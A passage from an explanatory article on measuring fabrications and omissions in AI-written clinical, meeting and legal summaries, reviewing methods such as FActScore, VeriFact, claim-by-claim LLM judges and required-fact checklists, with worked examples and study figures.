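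If the search misses a relevant passage, the judge can accept a false claim or reject a true one. Suppose the search for "warfarin continues" returns only line 2, which records her as taking warfarin since 2021. The judge will label the claim supported, which is correct on that evidence. If a long chart contains a normal heart scan on page 700 and the search misses it, the judge will report a fabrication that isn't one, because "unsupported" means only that the passages the search found don't support the claim.

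Ramnath and colleagues found invented content mostly at the end of dialogue summaries, so checking only the opening sentences is a poor shortcut.

### FActScore, the origin of the method

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) published the best-known early version in *FActScore*. They asked three systems of the time for biographies of 183 people, split the biographies into "atomic facts" (short sentences with one piece of information each), and checked these against Wikipedia. A response's score is the percentage of its atomic facts that Wikipedia supports, and a model's FActScore is the average across its responses. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%. Scoring whole sentences would have been much cruder, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. The average excludes prompts that a model declined, so a model can raise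 its score by declining to answer when it is unsure.

Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source does not conflict with itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these come reasonably close to meeting the assumptions.

Some facts in a patient chart matter far more than others, and a chart can contradict itself, as with the pharmacy list that still showed warfarin. Clinicians also disagree more often than one might expect about whether a chart supports a claim.

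Even when the source was Wikipedia, confirming that information was missing took work. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's facts that annotators had marked as unsupported. For seven of them, the annotators had to read an entire page, often to confirm that it left out something it should have mentioned if the claim were true. The annotators were wrong about another three, typically because the information was on a different page from the one about the person.

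### VeriFact, which checks claims against the patient's chart

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) checks claims against the patient's own record instead of Wikipedia. It also splits the record into short facts and stores each with its date and the type of note it came from. For every claim in the summary, it searches these facts by meaning and by shared words, a second model re-ranks the results, and an LLM judge reads up to 50 of them. In the 2025 version, Llama 3.1 70B split the text and judged the claims, and it had also written the AI summaries being tested.

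One of those summaries described a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. According to the summary, doctors had intubated him "due to worsening septic shock". The nursing notes showed that they had intubated him for a procedure and removed the tube soon afterwards, so VeriFact marked the claim "Not Supported". A search for the word "intubated" would not have caught this error, because only the reason was wrong. According to the summary, he was also vomiting on arrival. None of the retrieved facts mentioned vomiting, and VeriFact marked that claim "Not Addressed". Of the other 28 claims, it found support for 27 and marked one, about his heart condition, "Not Supported".

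"Not Addressed" covers claims like the invented heart scan, which the chart never mentions. "Not Supported" covers contradictions and claims with only partial support, so it includes some fabrications. VeriFact was poor at telling the two labels apart and often chose "Not Supported" where clinicians had chosen "Not Addressed". For human-written summaries, merging the labels raised its agreement with clinicians by 10 to 15 percentage points. The combined count of problem claims is therefore more trustworthy than the count for either label.

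To test VeriFact, Chung and colleagues collected about 13,000 statements from human-written and AI-written summaries of 100 hospital stays. Three clinicians checked each statement against the patient's notes and labeled it, which took 1,618 hours in total. The majority label served as the standard. On the AI-written summaries, VeriFact's best configurations matched the majority label for 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of claims. HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) reports 93.2% agreement in the final version of the study, which *NEJM AI* published in December 2025. Clinicians agreed with one another at most 88.5% of the time.

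Chung and colleagues took a gap of this kind as a sign that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician. But the comparison is uneven, because VeriFact's agreement with a consensus is a different measure from one clinician's agreement with another. If each clinician matches the consensus 94% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, two of them will agree on about 0.94 × 0.94 = 88% of claims, plus the few on which they make the same mistake. The 88.5% agreement between clinicians is therefore roughly what we would expect if each were about 94% reliable. VeriFact's 93.2% agreement with the consensus puts it level with them, which is still useful because fatigue doesn't affect a program.

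The consensus is also weakest for the claims that the check is meant to find. Most claims in the AI-written summaries had support, and clinicians easily agreed on those. Among the claims that at least one clinician marked "Not Supported", agreement fell to 34%. When three people split two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees, or 33%, so all three clinicians seldom chose "Not Supported" together. An overall agreement rate above 90% is therefore a poor measure of how well VeriFact, or anyone, recognizes a fabrication.

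Retrieval affected the results most. Agreement rose as the judge received more facts, and it was still rising at 50, the most the hardware could handle. The judge models were also all well behind current ones. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) lists versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 with 8 to 70 billion parameters. A stronger judge that reads more of the chart would probably do better, although a noisy consensus limits how much of the improvement anyone could measure.

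Splitting summaries into separate claims caused some odd errors. One AI summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and then several conditions the tests had ruled out, including an infection around the eye. The splitter wrongly paired these two and produced the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no eye infection, which makes no medical sense and wasn't in the summary.

VeriFact also treats the chart as true and complete. If a doctor corrects a mistake in a later note, the search can still return the old note as evidence. People who write summaries know things that aren't in the chart, from bedside conversations or notes in other systems. On human-written summaries, VeriFact agreed with the clinicians only 79.2% of the time about whether a claim had support, even after merging the two negative labels. If doctors edit an AI draft before the check, VeriFact is likely to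 flag some of their true additions as unsupported. It also won't flag the missing penicillin allergy, since it checks only what the summary contains.

### Cisco's test on 114 meetings

A checker that also has a list of what the summary should contain can measure fabrications and omissions in one run. Zhong, Wang and Zhang (April 2026) did this at Cisco, which makes the Webex meeting software, in *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline*. The study covers 34 city council meetings, 22 internal company meetings and 58 White House press briefings. GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1, all since superseded, summarized the meetings with the same prompts, giving 340 summaries, with two missing.

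The judges compared each summary with a reference list of the points and decisions in the meeting, not with the transcript. The lists averaged about 26 items for the White House briefings and 36 for the company meetings. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each drafted a list from the transcript. The pipeline then matched the two drafts, rechecked items that were uncertain or appeared in only one draft, and merged the rest. People reviewed only the lists for the company meetings.

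GPT-5 split each summary into claims. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 then worked separately as judges, marking each claim as accurate or inaccurate and each point on the list as covered or not. Their 680 runs produced these labels:

| Label | Count |
|---|---|
| Claim unsupported by the reference list | 5,619 |
| Fabricated fact | 3,224 |
| Factual error | 537 |
| Changed certainty | 131 |
| Claim contradicts the reference list | 114 |
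| Changed nature | 113 |
| Reference point missing from the summary | 2,200 |

The counts are of verdicts, so an error that both judges noticed is counted twice. For example, the 2,200 missing points correspond to about 1,100 distinct ones. Among the labels for inaccurate claims, the first two make up 91% and outright contradictions 1%. Many factual errors presumably contradict the record too, but counting them all as contradictions would raise that share only to 7%.

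Averages per summary show how the three models differ:

| | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 28.16 | 37.27 | 40.45 |
| Inaccurate claims | 12.05 | 16.05 | 18.00 |
| Inaccurate share | 42.8% | 43.1% | 44.5% |
| Reference points missed | 5.29 | 3.20 | 1.21 |
| Share of points missed | 19.9% | 12.2% | 4.6% |

GPT-5.1 wrote about 12 more claims per summary than GPT-4.1 mini, and the judges rejected roughly half of the extra claims. As a result, the number of inaccurate claims rose by half, but the share of claims that were inaccurate barely changed. The extra claims also reduced the number of missed points by 77%. GPT-5.1 added about one and a half inaccurate claims for every reference point it recovered.

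A team that compared only the share of inaccurate claims would call this a tie. Zhong and colleagues counted which model did better on each meeting and found no significant difference in accuracy between any two of the three, but the difference in missed points was overwhelming. People who have to correct the summaries would also notice the extra errors, because their work depends on the number of wrong claims (18) rather than the share (44.5%). Whether fewer omissions are worth more errors depends on which is easier to repair. A participant can strike out a wrong claim from memory, but someone who missed the meeting won't know to ask about a point the summary left out.

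The accuracy figures also depend more on the judge than the coverage figures do. Claude Sonnet 4 rated every model 7 to 9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-5 did, a larger gap than between any two of the models. On the council meetings, the two judges disagreed about which model was the most accurate. For coverage, both judges ranked the three models in the same order.

A summary can omit less without being less accurate. In a later run on the 56 council and company meetings, GPT-5.4 covered 87.5% of the reference points and GPT-4.1 covered 79.4%. Their accuracy was almost equal, at 74.5% and 73.9%. A longer summary with the same accuracy would still contain more wrong claims to find.

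### True claims that the reference list lacks

The judges checked the claims against a list that is itself a summary, so a true detail from the transcript counts as an error if the list leaves it out. An inaccurate share above 40% therefore doesn't mean that 40% of the claims were false.

The same thing happens on the worked chart. A judge who checks the ten claims against the doctor's list of six required facts, instead of the chart, finds support for only five. The patient's age and sex, the nosebleed and the X-ray request are marked unsupported, although all of them are in the chart. Precision for the same summary falls from 80% to 50%.

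In the Cisco study, this problem probably distorts the White House results most. The three models scored 42% to 47% on accuracy for the White House briefings, compared with 69% to 72% for the other meetings. The briefings make up about half of the meetings but produced 78% of the "unsupported" labels and 81% of the "fabricated" ones. Their summaries contained 1.41 claims for every point on the list, compared with about one for the other meetings. For the briefing of 10 January 2024, GPT-4.1 mini wrote 48 claims, while the list had 31 points. The two judges marked an average of 31 claims as unsupported and three or four as fabricated, and neither found a contradiction.

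Zhong and colleagues offer the coarse lists as a possible explanation, not a proven cause. The lack of human review can't be the whole explanation, since nobody reviewed the council lists either and those summaries scored about 70%. Looking up the rejected claims in the transcripts would directly test whether the coarse lists are the cause. Until someone does that, even the 3,224 "fabricated" labels can't be treated as a count of invented claims, because the judges based those labels on the same lists.

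The problem also affects the comparison between models. A more detailed summary is more likely to include something true that the list lacks, so some of GPT-5.1's additional "inaccurate" claims are probably correct. GPT-5.1's accuracy was 4.5 percentage points lower than GPT-4.1 mini's on the White House briefings, but only 1.5 points lower on the council meetings and 0.4 lower on the company meetings. On the council and company meetings, where the lists were detailed enough to be fair, GPT-5.1 covered about 12 percentage points more of the reference points with very little loss of accuracy.

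Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, found a similar effect when they changed what the checkers could consult. They compared human-written summaries with those of five LLMs, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. For one of their five datasets, articles on scientific research, the instructions invited writers to explain technical terms. The human summaries scored below the LLM average when only the source article counted as support, but recovered when the checkers could also use outside knowledge. Such background doesn't belong in a patient summary, but the ranking of the writers still depended on what the checkers could consult.

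The remedy is to measure coverage against the list and precision against the transcript. If checking every claim against a long transcript is impractical, a judge can compare the claims with the list first and look up only the unmatched ones in the transcript. Zhong and colleagues propose a separate label for claims that the transcript supports and the list omits. With such a label, readers could tell from the White House figures how much of the problem lies in the summaries.

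### One score for the whole summary

Some evaluators skip the claims and ask a judge to score the entire summary at once. Zhong and colleagues tried this with DeepEval, a general-purpose evaluation tool, using GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and the same reference lists. These are the results for accuracy on the White House briefings:

| Summarizer | Claim by claim | One overall score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.465 | 0.911 |
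| GPT-5 mini | 0.440 | 0.936 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.420 | 0.986 |

The two methods rank the models in opposite orders. The overall judge was instructed to penalize unsupported additions and invented details, yet it gave nearly full marks to summaries in which more than half of the claims had no match in the list. Part of the difference may arise because the overall judge, GPT-4.1 mini, is a weaker model than the two that checked the claims.

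If most of the additional details were in the transcripts, 0.986 could be closer to the truth than 0.420. That would be luck, because the overall judge had only the list to compare with and no information about which additions were real. A reviewer can find mistakes in the claim verdicts by looking up each rejected claim, but an overall score doesn't identify any claims to check.

A single score also lets good writing make up for factual errors. In the study by Liu and colleagues, annotators rated several qualities separately and found the summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 more coherent than the human ones, but less faithful to the source. Averaging the two ratings would partly cancel out the difference in faithfulness, which matters most in a medical or legal summary.

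### Flags that people reject

LLM judges can report errors that people don't accept, even when they check separate claims against the right record. In *CliniCIRCA* (Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro turned 52 hospital discharge summaries into dated timelines and then into short chronological accounts. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 262 errors in the accounts, and human reviewers upheld 39 (15%).

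Only 5 of the 262 flags concerned facts. The other 257 concerned dates, under strict rules that, for example, forbade grouping an event with an exact date and one with an approximate date, even if both fell on the same day. The reviewers upheld 5 of the 100 flags on a single account and 34 of the 162 flags (21%) on the rest. The study is good evidence that a judge can over-apply a fussy rule, but weak evidence about how often judges wrongly report fabrications.

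Zhang and colleagues recommend using the judge to rank summaries for human review, not to measure an error rate. In support, they report substantial agreement (a kappa of 0.77) on whether an account contained any error. However, the reviewers' error counts included only errors that the judge had flagged. The judge flagged nothing in 34 of the 52 accounts, so those 34 automatically counted as agreement, and the kappa doesn't account for errors the judge missed.

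In an earlier stage of the same project, reviewers checked all 15,891 events in the timelines, whether or not the judge had objected to them. They found 608 dating errors and the judge found 602, but many of the errors were different ones. A judge can therefore miss real errors and report false ones even when its total is close to the reviewers' total. This judge missed almost all of a group of 175 errors in which the timeline gave a date to something the note had left undated, such as a medication the patient took before admission.

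False alarms pile up when real errors are rare. Take 1,000 claims, of which 20 are fabrications, and a judge that catches 90% of fabrications but also flags 5% of sound claims. It will flag 18 fabrications and 49 sound claims. Only about a quarter of its flags are correct, and the apparent fabrication rate is 6.7% when the true rate is 2%. Anyone who knows the judge's two error rates can correct for this:

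true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In this example, that gives (6.7% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 2%. To estimate the two rates, people have to check a random sample of the claims the judge passed as well as the ones it flagged. This sample is also useful before training a summarizer on a judge's verdicts, because with flags like those in *CliniCIRCA* the model would learn mostly from the judge's mistakes.

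The strict judges in the scribe audit by Fox and colleagues raised few false alarms, but they seem to have dismissed genuine errors.

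## Finding omissions by first listing what should be there

A claim-by-claim check can't find the missing penicillin allergy. On current evidence, it barely helps to give a judge the chart and the summary and ask whether anything important is missing, although this takes only one extra sentence in the prompt.

### Why "is anything missing?" is a poor question

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the companion to their scribe census, Fox and colleagues tested whether LLM judges can find omissions. They expected poor results because an omission leaves the judge nothing to look up. An earlier experiment, AbsenceBench, also suggested that judges would do poorly. Given an original document and an edited copy, models were good at spotting insertions but much worse at spotting deletions. Putting a marker in each gap recovered much of the loss, but that doesn't help with a real summary,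 because the omissions must be found before they can be marked.

DeLucia, Huang and colleagues got a similar result with a different task in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026). They asked three judge models whether medical chatbots had given patients complete answers. The judges' AUC, the chance that a judge ranks a randomly chosen incomplete answer as worse than a complete one, was between 0.49 and 0.66. Guessing gives 0.5. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read more than 90% of all answers. Even when a judge and a clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, they named the same main omission only 24.6% of the time. Part of that disagreement may come from the task, because there is no source record to show what a chatbot's answer should include.

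### Removing one fact at a time

Measuring how often judges notice omissions requires notes with known omissions. Clinicians' notes are the usual reference, but when Fox and colleagues compared 98 of them from two public collections with their transcripts, every note had at least one material discrepancy. The UK notes averaged 10.7 and the US notes 7.1. This probably overstates the problem, because a single model checked the notes against a strict standard and the UK notes are brief by design. Still, scoring a scribe against these notes would penalize it for including facts that the clinician had left out.

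The team therefore built a list of required facts from each transcript. A model listed the facts and quoted the transcript for each, and three model critics checked the list. For 27 consultations that the team had written itself, the model recovered 646 of the 650 facts on the human lists. It also listed about 42 facts per consultation, compared with 24 on the human lists, so a further pass kept only the facts whose absence would lead a competent clinician to call the note deficient. The team used these lists to repair the clinicians' notes, then made test versions that each contained one error.

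The main test set has 293 notes with one omission, 202 with one added or altered statement, and 112 intact notes. Two models graded the severity of each removed fact with a written rubric. A fact is *critical* if getting it wrong could plausibly change what a clinician does or put the patient at risk. It is *supporting* if its loss only weakens the note, and *peripheral* if the loss has no plausible clinical consequence. Where the models disagreed, the lower grade counted. The team also recorded how much of the fact survived elsewhere in the note:

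| What survived | Critical | Supporting | Peripheral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85 | 36 | 29 | 150 |
| A fragment | 44 | 34 | 8 | 86 |
| A full restatement | 22 | 33 | 2 | 57 |

Removing a fact completely was difficult because clinical notes are repetitive. In these notes, 32% of the mapped facts appeared more than once. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 55 failed the team's checks, mostly because some of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally.

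Eight versions of an ordinary judge then scored the notes. They differed in whether the prompt asked only if the note's statements were supported or also if the note was complete, whether the judge gave a yes/no verdict or a score out of ten, and whether it answered once or eight times. All eight used the same GPT-family model without extended reasoning. Each judge scored the flawed note and its intact version separately, and the team calculated the fraction of pairs in which the flawed note scored lower, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The judges reached 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered statements, but 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

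In real use, there is no intact version for comparison, so the judge has to assess a single note. The best judge that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the intact ones. A yes/no judge flagged 42.3% of the notes with an omission, but it also flagged 32.1% of the intact ones, which is too many for a hospital to send back.

Physicians may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-drafted patient messages in which physicians caught a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether omissions or false statements. That rate is poor, but it doesn't suggest that people find omissions especially hard to spot.

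### Rewording, voting and thinking longer

The prompt for the team's production judge contained the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting the line did not improve detection, which went from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised detection to 25.6%, but all three versions flagged 12.1% of the intact notes. Asking eight times instead of once gave only small gains.

Fox and colleagues also used GEPA, a program that reads a judge's mistakes and rewrites its prompt. In the main search, none of the gains carried over to new consultations. An earlier search had produced a prompt that told the judge to list the transcript's facts and then look for each one in the note. It had performed badly because the judge had no reasoning budget and too little room to write out the list. When the team gave the judge that room, the same prompt made it the best detector in the study.

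More reasoning also raised an ordinary judge's score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. But it helped at least as much with added and altered statements, so the gap between the two kinds of error did not narrow.

### One verdict per fact

The team's own method has four steps:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. Another model removes duplicates and unsupported facts, and grades the rest by severity.
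3. A judge decides for each fact whether the note contains it.
4. The system flags the note if a critical fact is absent.

With a list of expected items for the example chart, the judge would check whether the summary mentions a penicillin allergy instead of having to work out what the summary lacks. That check is as easy as looking up the heart scan.

A simpler version, without the severity grades, scored 0.786 on omissions in a held-out set of notes, while the best ordinary judge ranged from 0.53 to 0.65 on the same notes. To see what made the difference, Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the list of facts but still asked for one overall score. Adding the list raised its result from 0.570 to 0.634, about 30% of the total improvement. The rest seems to come from requiring a separate verdict on each fact. They ran the judge with the list only once, so this split is rough.

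The fourth step matters because omitting one fact out of about 38 barely changes average coverage, which was 95.3% of the listed facts for intact notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission. With the same verdicts and the same rate of false alarms, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of the flawed notes, while a cutoff on average coverage caught 7.6%. Average coverage is a reasonable way to compare two products over hundreds of summaries, but a poor way to detect an omission in a single summary.

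On the full test set, the rule caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and flagged 2.7% of the intact ones. The GEPA prompt caught 36.9% and flagged 6.2%. Even for critical omissions, the prompt caught 58.9% and the rule 39.7%. The prompt cost about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the rule, but it returned only a score, while the rule identified the missing fact. Extending the rule to supporting facts would catch 59.0% of all the flawed notes but would also flag 35.7% of the intact ones, because good notes often leave out supporting facts.

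The method resembles the way the team built the test, which could explain why it wins. But Fox and colleagues report that a separate fact-checking recipe with its own prompts did about as well, at 0.80. They also showed a physician ten notes on which the new method and an ordinary judge disagreed, without saying which was which, and the physician sided with the new method every time. However, the physician is an author of the study, and ten notes is a small sample. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* supports the finding that ordinary judges fail, but it doesn't test the new method.

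Results on real scribe notes are less impressive. The team tested 87 census notes with a verified omission and 174 with no verified error. With its original cutoff, the GEPA prompt flagged 85.1% of the notes with an omission and 44.2% of those with no verified error. After the team reset the cutoff on these notes, the prompt flagged 32.2% and 5.2%, compared with 29.9% and 9.8% for an ordinary judge. The rule about critical facts, which nobody has recalibrated yet, flagged 51.7% and 22.4%. Some of these false alarms may be real omissions that the strict census panel rejected. More encouragingly, 34 of the rule's 45 correct flags were for the same missing fact that the panel identified.

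Listing what should be there doesn't replace the claim-by-claim check, since the full method scored only 0.66 at separating notes with added or altered statements from intact ones. CARE, a safety layer for medical summaries, also has separate detectors for omissions and for added or altered statements.

### When the fact survives under another heading

Suppose a longer summary of the chart leaves penicillin out of its "Allergies" section, but its plan reads "doxycycline, given her penicillin allergy". A judge looking for the allergy finds it in the plan and passes the summary. The rule about critical facts caught none of the 57 cases like this in the test set. The GEPA prompt caught four, or 7.0%, which is about the same as its false alarm rate. More reasoning did not help either.

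Whether the judge is wrong depends on the hospital's rule for facts in the wrong section. In 37 of the 61 such cases in the whole collection, the surviving statement was in the assessment or plan, where a careful reader would find it. But in 55 of the 61, it was under a different heading from the deleted statement.

If a misplaced fact counts as missing, the required-fact list also needs to include the section where each fact belongs. The judge could then check, for example, whether the allergy section mentions penicillin. Fox and colleagues propose scoring each section separately along these lines, but they have not tested it.

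### Where the list comes from

This approach predates LLMs. Reiter (2026), in *Dont ignore omissions!*, traces it to the 2004 Pyramid method, which checks summaries against an agreed list of content. Because most summaries should leave out most of their source, he argues that the list should depend on the summary's purpose and user, and that writing it requires knowledge of the field. Researchers have paid little attention to omission. His quick search of papers from ACL 2025, a leading language-technology conference, found 96 that mentioned hallucination and none that mentioned omission.

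The most convenient way to list the required facts is to take them from a human-written summary, but the list will then lack anything the summary's writer forgot. Experts can instead write one checklist for a whole type of record. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) used a 26-item checklist for civil-rights lawsuits, with items such as the filing date, the parties and the remedies sought. The checklist was incomplete even for this one type of case, as 78% of the expert-written summaries contained facts outside it, with an average of 6.8 such facts. Dou and colleagues therefore extracted those facts from the expert summaries and scored them separately.

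Dou and colleagues tested 12 models on 100 cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. It included 55.3% of the checklist information in the expert summaries, although its prompt had defined every item. Of the checklist information it wrote, 66.6% matched the experts' version. They conclude that models omit more than they hallucinate. The 66.6% precision figure has the same weakness as Cisco's, because a true detail that the expert left out counts against the model, but correcting this would only strengthen their conclusion.

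Extracting the checklist items directly from the documents, one chunk at a time, raised recall by an average of 28 percentage points over the top models' summaries. The models could evidently find much of the information they left out, so a list may be as useful for writing a summary as for checking it.

A model can also draw up the list from the record itself, as Fox and colleagues did. This works for any record, but the lists tend to be too long. The separate method in their study checked about 62 facts per consultation, and the obvious rule of flagging any note that didn't cover them all flagged 98.7% of the intact notes. A list is only useful once someone has decided which facts matter, which is harder than finding them.

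### Ranking facts by their effect on a diagnosis

Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025), in *MED-OMIT*, make that decision with a simulated differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. They apply it to the part of a clinical note that records the patient's history. GPT-4 does all the work:

1. It extracts the facts from the conversation between doctor and patient.
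2. It marks each fact that the summary omits, even in part. "Pain" for "severe pain" counts as an omission.
3. It lists up to ten possible diagnoses, working from the conversation so that the summary's gaps can't affect them.
4. It grades each fact's importance to those diagnoses as critical (1 point), important (0.5) or other (0.1).
5. It groups the facts that support or refute each diagnosis through the same bodily mechanism. In a group of *n* facts, each gets a uniqueness score of 1/*n*.
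6. Each omitted fact counts with its importance or its highest uniqueness score, whichever is larger, and the total is the summary's penalty.

The uniqueness score keeps clues to unlikely diseases from being discounted. If cough and fever both point to an infection, each scores 1/2, because a doctor who reads about only one of them can still suspect the infection. If eating iceberg lettuce is the only clue to a *Listeria* infection, it scores 1, however unlikely the infection is.

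In one example, a 49-year-old woman felt tired and dizzy. Her summary omitted her low hemoglobin (1 point), her slightly reduced heart function (0.5), and three facts worth 0.1 each, including a trip to Vermont and two cheeseburgers, for a total of 1.8 points. If the doctor had suspected Lyme disease, which ticks carry, the trip to Vermont might have been critical.

Three doctors checked 330 facts from 60 conversations. They agreed with GPT-4 80.0% of the time about whether the summary omitted a fact, and 89.3% of the time about how important the fact was. The second figure is less trustworthy because the doctors saw GPT-4's answer on importance and could change it, while for omission they started with no answer filled in. People often leave a reasonable-looking answer alone, so the two percentages don't show that importance is easier to judge.

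The weights also made little difference to the comparison of models, and the ranking is the same without them. Schumacher and colleagues tested eight models, from Llama 2 70B, which omitted an average of 9.82 facts per summary, to GPT-4, which omitted 3.72. Dividing each model's penalty by its number of omissions gives between 0.63 and 0.66 points per omission for all eight. The weights are more useful within a summary, where a reviewer can use them to decide which gap to repair first. GPT-4 ranked first in a test that it also judged, although its lead over GPT-4o was small.

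A larger problem is that medical records are used for more than diagnosis. On the worked chart, the penicillin allergy neither supports nor refutes pneumonia, so by these rules it would probably score 0.1, the same as the cheeseburgers, even though it matters for treatment. The doctors' agreement can't reveal this problem, because they too were asked about the effect on the diagnosis. A list for a prescriber would also need to rank facts by their effect on treatment.

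### Looking for gaps without a list

EmbedKDECheck uses text embeddings to detect omissions. An embedding represents a piece of text as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. If a passage of the record has nothing near it in the summary, the summary may have left it out. Computing embeddings requires far less processing than having a large model judge every fact, which makes the approach attractive for screening thousands of summaries.

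But distance only measures whether something is missing, not whether it matters. In the worked chart, the summary omits both the year the patient started warfarin and her allergy, and distance doesn't show that the allergy is more important. Embeddings can also place a sentence close to its opposite, so "give ibuprofen" may appear to cover "do not give ibuprofen". This kind of method could help choose which summaries to check first, but someone still has to decide which omissions matter.

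### Issues, reasons and conclusions in court opinions

For judicial opinions, the list can be based on the recognizable parts of their arguments. *ARC* (Elaraby and Litman, 2026) used 1,049 Canadian cases in which annotators had marked the sentences giving the *issues* (the legal questions), the *reasons* for the decision and the *conclusions*. These sentences make up 7.66% of the opinions but 66.51% of the experts' summaries, so a summarizer has to pick out a small amount of essential text from a lot of other material.

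GPT-4o splits each important argument into short facts, and an LLM judge marks each fact as covered, missing or wrong. For example, if an argument concludes that the defendant was 10% at fault for an accident and the plaintiff 90%, a summary that mentions only the accident misses both percentages, and one that swaps them gets both wrong. An argument's score is the fraction of its facts that the summary covers, and the summary's score is the average over all arguments. If a summary covers two of the four facts in one argument and the only fact in another, it scores (0.5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.75.

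Elaraby and Litman tested eight small open-weight models, all well behind current ones. The prompt asked for a summary of about the same length as the experts' and did not mention arguments. They also tested 40 computer-graphics articles, in which the parts were the authors' own claims, background claims and data. These are the results with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B as the judge:

| Summarizer | Score, court opinions | Facts missing | Facts wrong | Score, articles |
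|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human summaries | 0.982 | – | – | 0.813 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.725 | 27.8% | 3.2% | 0.806 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.722 | 28.7% | 3.1% | 0.797 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.710 | 29.5% | 3.6% | 0.759 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.678 | 33.1% | 3.3% | 0.793 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.639 | 36.5% | 4.2% | 0.740 |
| Mistral 8B | 0.608 | 40.4% | 3.7% | 0.697 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.545 | 45.1% | 5.7% | 0.631 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.539 | 46.9% | 4.9% | 0.628 |

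On the court opinions (the two middle columns), the models left out 8 to 11 times as many required facts as they got wrong. The method checks only the facts on the list and would not detect an invented ruling, so omissions may not outnumber fabrications by the same factor.

Coverage scores need a human baseline, because a score of 0.8 is about as good as a human summary on the articles but would be far below one on the opinions. The articles' list came from sentences that annotators had rated "very relevant", and even the human summaries left out nearly a fifth of that material.

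Two legal experts rated 87 of the summaries used to check the method. The method's scores correlated with their average rating at 0.59 with GPT-4o as the judge and 0.64 with the DeepSeek model. ROUGE-1, an older measure that counts words shared with a reference text, reached 0.54. With so few summaries, that is a slim advantage. The better argument for the newer method is that it shows a lawyer which reason is missing, which ROUGE-1 can't do.

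An argument's position also affected whether the summary included it. The models drew mostly on the beginning and end of an opinion, while the experts' summaries showed no such pattern. Coverage was lower when the important arguments came later, but the correlations on the full set of cases were only −0.14 to −0.21, so average position explains less than 5% of the variation. Such a correlation can also miss poor coverage of the middle of a document, because it measures only whether coverage falls steadily from beginning to end.

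The models covered conclusions better than issues or reasons, even after Elaraby and Litman adjusted for length and position. A lawyer who reads such a summary may learn who won but not why, and the reasons are usually what another court would follow.

### Lists that lawyers can work with

Depositions, the transcripts of sworn testimony taken before a trial, don't have their arguments marked. In *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026) built a prototype in which a model extracts a list of facts from the transcript, with the page and line of each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes the summaries. Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model, marks each fact as fully present in the summary (2), partly present (1) or missing (0), and explains which part is missing.

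A lawyer can use the list to choose between two summaries. The screen highlights the facts that appear in both and those that appear in only one, and separately lists those missing from both. To repair a single summary, the lawyer can click on a missing fact to open the passage in the transcript, then decide whether to add it. The prototype also checks citations. In one example, a summary described a $10 million life insurance policy, but the cited testimony gave the amount without mentioning life insurance.

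This seems a sensible use of an imperfect judge, because the lawyer can dismiss a false alarm with one click and no fact enters the summary automatically. But Farzi and colleagues only demonstrate it on nine depositions and don't study whether it helps lawyers find more omissions or work faster. The list can also be incomplete. If the model overlooks an answer on page 180, the screen won't show it as missing, and a lawyer who has worked through every item may trust the summary more than they should. Fox and colleagues' recovery of 646 out of 650 facts is reassuring for short consultations, but a deposition can run to hundreds of pages.

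The prototype treats all facts as equally important. Farzi and colleagues plan to let lawyers add facts and mark some as vital, so the people who need the summary would decide which facts matter most.

### One summary, scored for a pharmacist and a surgeon

If importance depends on the reader, a coverage score might seem to be just an opinion with a percentage sign. The worked summary can test this. Suppose a pharmacist will use it to check a prescription for the possible pneumonia, and a surgeon will use it to plan an operation next week. Each names six facts:

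| Pharmacist needs | In the summary? | Surgeon needs | In the summary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin allergy | No | Penicillin allergy | No |
| Warfarin stopped on 3 March | Yes | Warfarin stopped on 3 March | Yes |
| Possible pneumonia | Yes | Possible pneumonia | Yes |
| The allergic reaction was facial swelling | No | Atrial fibrillation | Yes |
| Kidney function down since January | No | Recent nosebleed | Yes |
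| No ibuprofen | Yes | Chest X-ray requested | Yes |
| **Coverage** | **3/6 = 50%** | **Coverage** | **5/6 = 83%** |

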